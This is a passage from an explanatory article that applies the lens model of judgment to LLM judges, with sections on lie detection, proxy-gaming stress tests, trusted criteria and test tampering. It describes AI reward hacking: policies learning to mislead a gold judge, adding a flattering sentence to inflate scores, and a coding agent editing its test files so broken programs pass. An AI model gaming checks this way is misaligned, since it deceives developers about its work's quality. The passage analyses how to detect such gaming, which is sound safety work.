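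Correlations also don't measure how lenient a judge is. Before guidance, DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5 percent of the applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68 percent, although both had cosine similarities near zero and accuracies near 50 percent. This offset does not affect how a judge ranks responses to one prompt, but it changes how many responses pass when the judge decides on each one separately.

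### Why people are bad at catching lies

The best-known use of the equation to explain poor judgment concerns lie detection. People distinguish lies from truths correctly about 54 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Researchers had often blamed false beliefs, such as the idea that liars avoid eye contact. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, combined earlier results to test this explanation and obtained:

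0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

By these figures, judges weighted the cues in nearly the right proportions, and the main limit was that liars and truth-tellers behave much alike. Achievement would rise only to 0.23 with perfect matching (G = 1) and to 0.33 with perfect consistency (R_s = 1). If behavior predicted lying as well as cues predict the criterion in the average lens study (R_e = 0.80), achievement would be 0.47 with no change in the judges.

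People's reports of which cues they relied on were misleading. They most often named gaze aversion, but eye contact correlated with their judgments of lying at only −0.15, compared with −0.59 for seeming competent. Across 57 cues, a cue's correlation with actual lying correlated at 0.59 with its correlation with judgments of lying. People treated the cues as stronger than they were, with an average correlation of about 0.25 with judgments and 0.09 with actual lying, but this does not lower G.

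Hartwig and Bond concluded that teaching people better cues would help little and that interviewers should instead try to make lies easier to detect. In one experiment they describe, interviewers knew that a suspect's fingerprints were on a briefcase but did not mention it. Liars often contradicted this evidence by denying they had been near the briefcase. The counterpart for a language model would be to require checkable working or sources instead of retraining the judge on the same weak cues.

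The matching figure of 0.93 is uncertain. Hartwig and Bond inferred G from the other three terms by assuming that C was zero, because they knew of no deception study that had reported C. They note that a C between 0.02 and 0.06, the range for the average in Karelaia and Hogarth's collection, would put G between 0.73 and 0.86. But lie-catchers have to pick up the cues themselves, and judges who did so in that collection had a mean C of 0.13. That would lower G to 0.51, and perfect matching would then raise achievement from 0.21 to 0.32. The case against training people therefore depends partly on an unmeasured number. The terms also came from different sets of studies, with 59 samples for R_e and 30 for R_s.

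Later work suggests the cues may be even weaker. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022) describes a simulation in which slight publication bias was enough to produce evidence like the published record even if people could not use any cue to spot lies. The more often researchers had studied a cue, the less evidence there was that it worked, and flexible coding of behavior had probably inflated the estimates. These findings support Hartwig and Bond's conclusion about weak cues but undermine their estimate of matching, because G largely measures agreement with noise when R_e is near zero.

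Meta-analyses report accuracies of about 70 to 75 percent after training in particular methods, which appear to contradict the claim that instruction helps little. Brennen and Magnussen point to publication bias and design problems in these studies, and critics who reanalyzed the data behind one of the estimates found a much smaller benefit. Another estimate fell from about 70 to 58 percent after researchers separated what a statistical rule could achieve with the cues (R_e) from what people achieved (r_a). Confusing the two makes judges look more accurate than they are.

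### Flagging individual responses

The lens statistics describe a set of responses as a whole, so they cannot identify which ones are hacks. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) introduces the Evaluator Stress Test for this purpose. The test makes controlled changes that should not affect quality, such as changes of format, and checks whether the meaning stayed the same. It is meant to separate score gains that depend on such features from gains due to better content. In lens terms, it measures the causal utilization of cues that should have no weight.

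The researchers tested it on language models and on reinforcement learning agents in simulated environments, where an agent might exploit a bug in the physics.

| Setting | Cases labeled by people | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models: 4 tasks, 2 model sizes, 2 training methods, 2 judges | 1,200 | 74.2% | 78.6% |
| Simulated environments: 15 environments, 5 algorithms | 2,156 | 78.4% | 81.7% |

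Precision is the share of flagged cases that were gaming, and recall is the share of gaming cases that the test flagged. On language models, about a quarter of the flags were wrong, and the test missed about a fifth of the gaming cases. Precision depends on how common gaming is. If half of the 1,200 cases involved gaming, the reported figures would imply that the test flags 27 percent of honest responses. With the same error rates, if only 5 percent of responses involved gaming, 13 percent of the flags would be correct.

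The paper also tracks the correlation between the proxy and true quality during training, which is close to following r_a across checkpoints. This tracking transferred directly between the two settings, but the perturbations had to be redesigned for each. Warning signs appeared before quality declined. Using the test to correct training raised the language models' win rate with human evaluators by 8.3 points and reduced hacking in the simulated environments by 54.6 percent.

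A falling G can direct attention to a cue, and a stress test can then show which responses' scores depend on it. But a response whose score stays the same under every perturbation may still be bad, for example because it confidently repeats a false claim.

### Finding a criterion to trust

The procedure requires trustworthy quality labels at every checkpoint, but only for a sample of responses. For example, eight responses to each of 200 prompts would require 1,600 labels per checkpoint, far fewer than the responses a reward model scores during a long training run.

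Developers can also concentrate the labels on tasks with known answers. Zhang and colleagues did something similar in a separate part of their benchmark, where they used trusted evidence to establish the right answer and could therefore measure correctness as well as the influence of a cue. But a policy optimized against a reward model may learn different tricks on essays than on arithmetic, so good results on checkable tasks do not guarantee good results elsewhere.

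A stronger LLM judge is a cheaper criterion, but it may share the training judge's errors. Suppose the residuals of the two judges in the two-cue example correlate at 0.50 (C = 0.50) because both give higher scores for some unlisted feature that adds nothing to quality. Measured achievement would be 0.67 instead of 0.40. A high or rising C can be a bad sign when the criterion is another model. Liu and colleagues' policies, for example, learned to mislead their gold judge.

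### Cues that nobody listed

The judge's explanations are a poor way to complete the list of cues. *The Silent Judge* found that such explanations cited clarity, fluency or completeness instead of the labels that had shifted the verdicts. At each checkpoint, a developer could instead rerun Movva and colleagues' method of extracting cues from the text.

A change in C or R_s can show that a feature is missing from the list, but not which one. This signal disappears if every response has the missing feature. Suppose the policy learns to end every answer with the same flattering sentence, which adds 2 points to each score. Subtracting the prompt averages removes those 2 points, so all five numbers stay the same.

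Pooling the checkpoint's responses with the reference policy's responses to the same prompts makes the presence of the sentence vary again. Its effect would then appear as a gain in score without a gain in quality. Someone still has to notice the sentence to explain the gain, but the developer at least knows where to look.

### Curves and causes

The regressions are linear, but quality and scores may not depend linearly on the cues. The small values of C in studies of people suggest that weighted sums miss little of what makes human judgment accurate. People could still be using cues nonlinearly, since nonlinear use unrelated to the criterion lowers R_s but leaves C near zero. A neural network also may not resemble people in this respect.

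A developer can add squares and products of the cues to both regressions. If R_s then rises substantially on new prompts, the judge was using the listed cues nonlinearly. If R_s barely changes, unlisted features are the more likely explanation.

Refitting the regressions at each checkpoint also captures some curvature. For the earlier length-only judge, the slope of quality on length would go from positive to zero to negative, but the first fit alone would not show this.

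Regression weights do not establish causes. The developer can check them by making counterfactual pairs from the checkpoint's own responses and scoring both versions with the judge and the criterion. The criterion scores matter because an unchanged judge score is a fault only if the change affected quality.

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this kind of intervention on seven LLM judges in four domains. They made minimal changes to a text's meaning and, as controls, changes only to its register (style of wording). Human annotators determined which way each change in meaning should move the verdict. Three separate model families generated the changes, verified them and judged the results, which reduced the risk that one family's biases would affect every step.

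When compared at similar levels of stability, the judges scored 0.945 for staying the same under changes of register but only 0.319 for responding to changes of meaning. They tended to notice when a claim became broader but largely missed it when a claim expressed stronger commitment. Tests of surface bias alone would have made these judges look good, because a judge can ignore irrelevant cues and still underuse valid ones, in the lens model's terms.

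### Tampering with the test

Some hacks change the judge instead of displaying a cue to it. For example, a coding agent might rewrite the tests meant to check its work. The procedure assumes that the judge stays frozen, but those tests are part of the judge.

Suppose an agent writes 100 programs, of which 50 work. The tests are passed by 45 of the working programs and 5 of the broken ones, so the correlation between passing and working is 0.80. After training, the agent still writes 50 working programs, but it edits the tests so that 40 more of the broken ones pass. Now 45 working programs and 45 broken ones pass, and the correlation is zero.

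A lens analysis that included only properties of the code, such as its length or the number of comments, could show that achievement fell but not why. If the developer also used the edited tests as the criterion, judge and criterion would agree perfectly at every checkpoint, so the criterion has to come from tests that the agent cannot access.

The developer could also add "edited a test file" to the list of cues. In this example, editing correlates at −0.82 with whether a program works and at +0.27 with whether it passes, so it would appear as a reversed cue. The agent would also have to be unable to alter the record of edits. Reweighting the cues would not fix the problem, because the agent could edit the tests again to get around any new weights, so the developer has to deny it write access to the test files.
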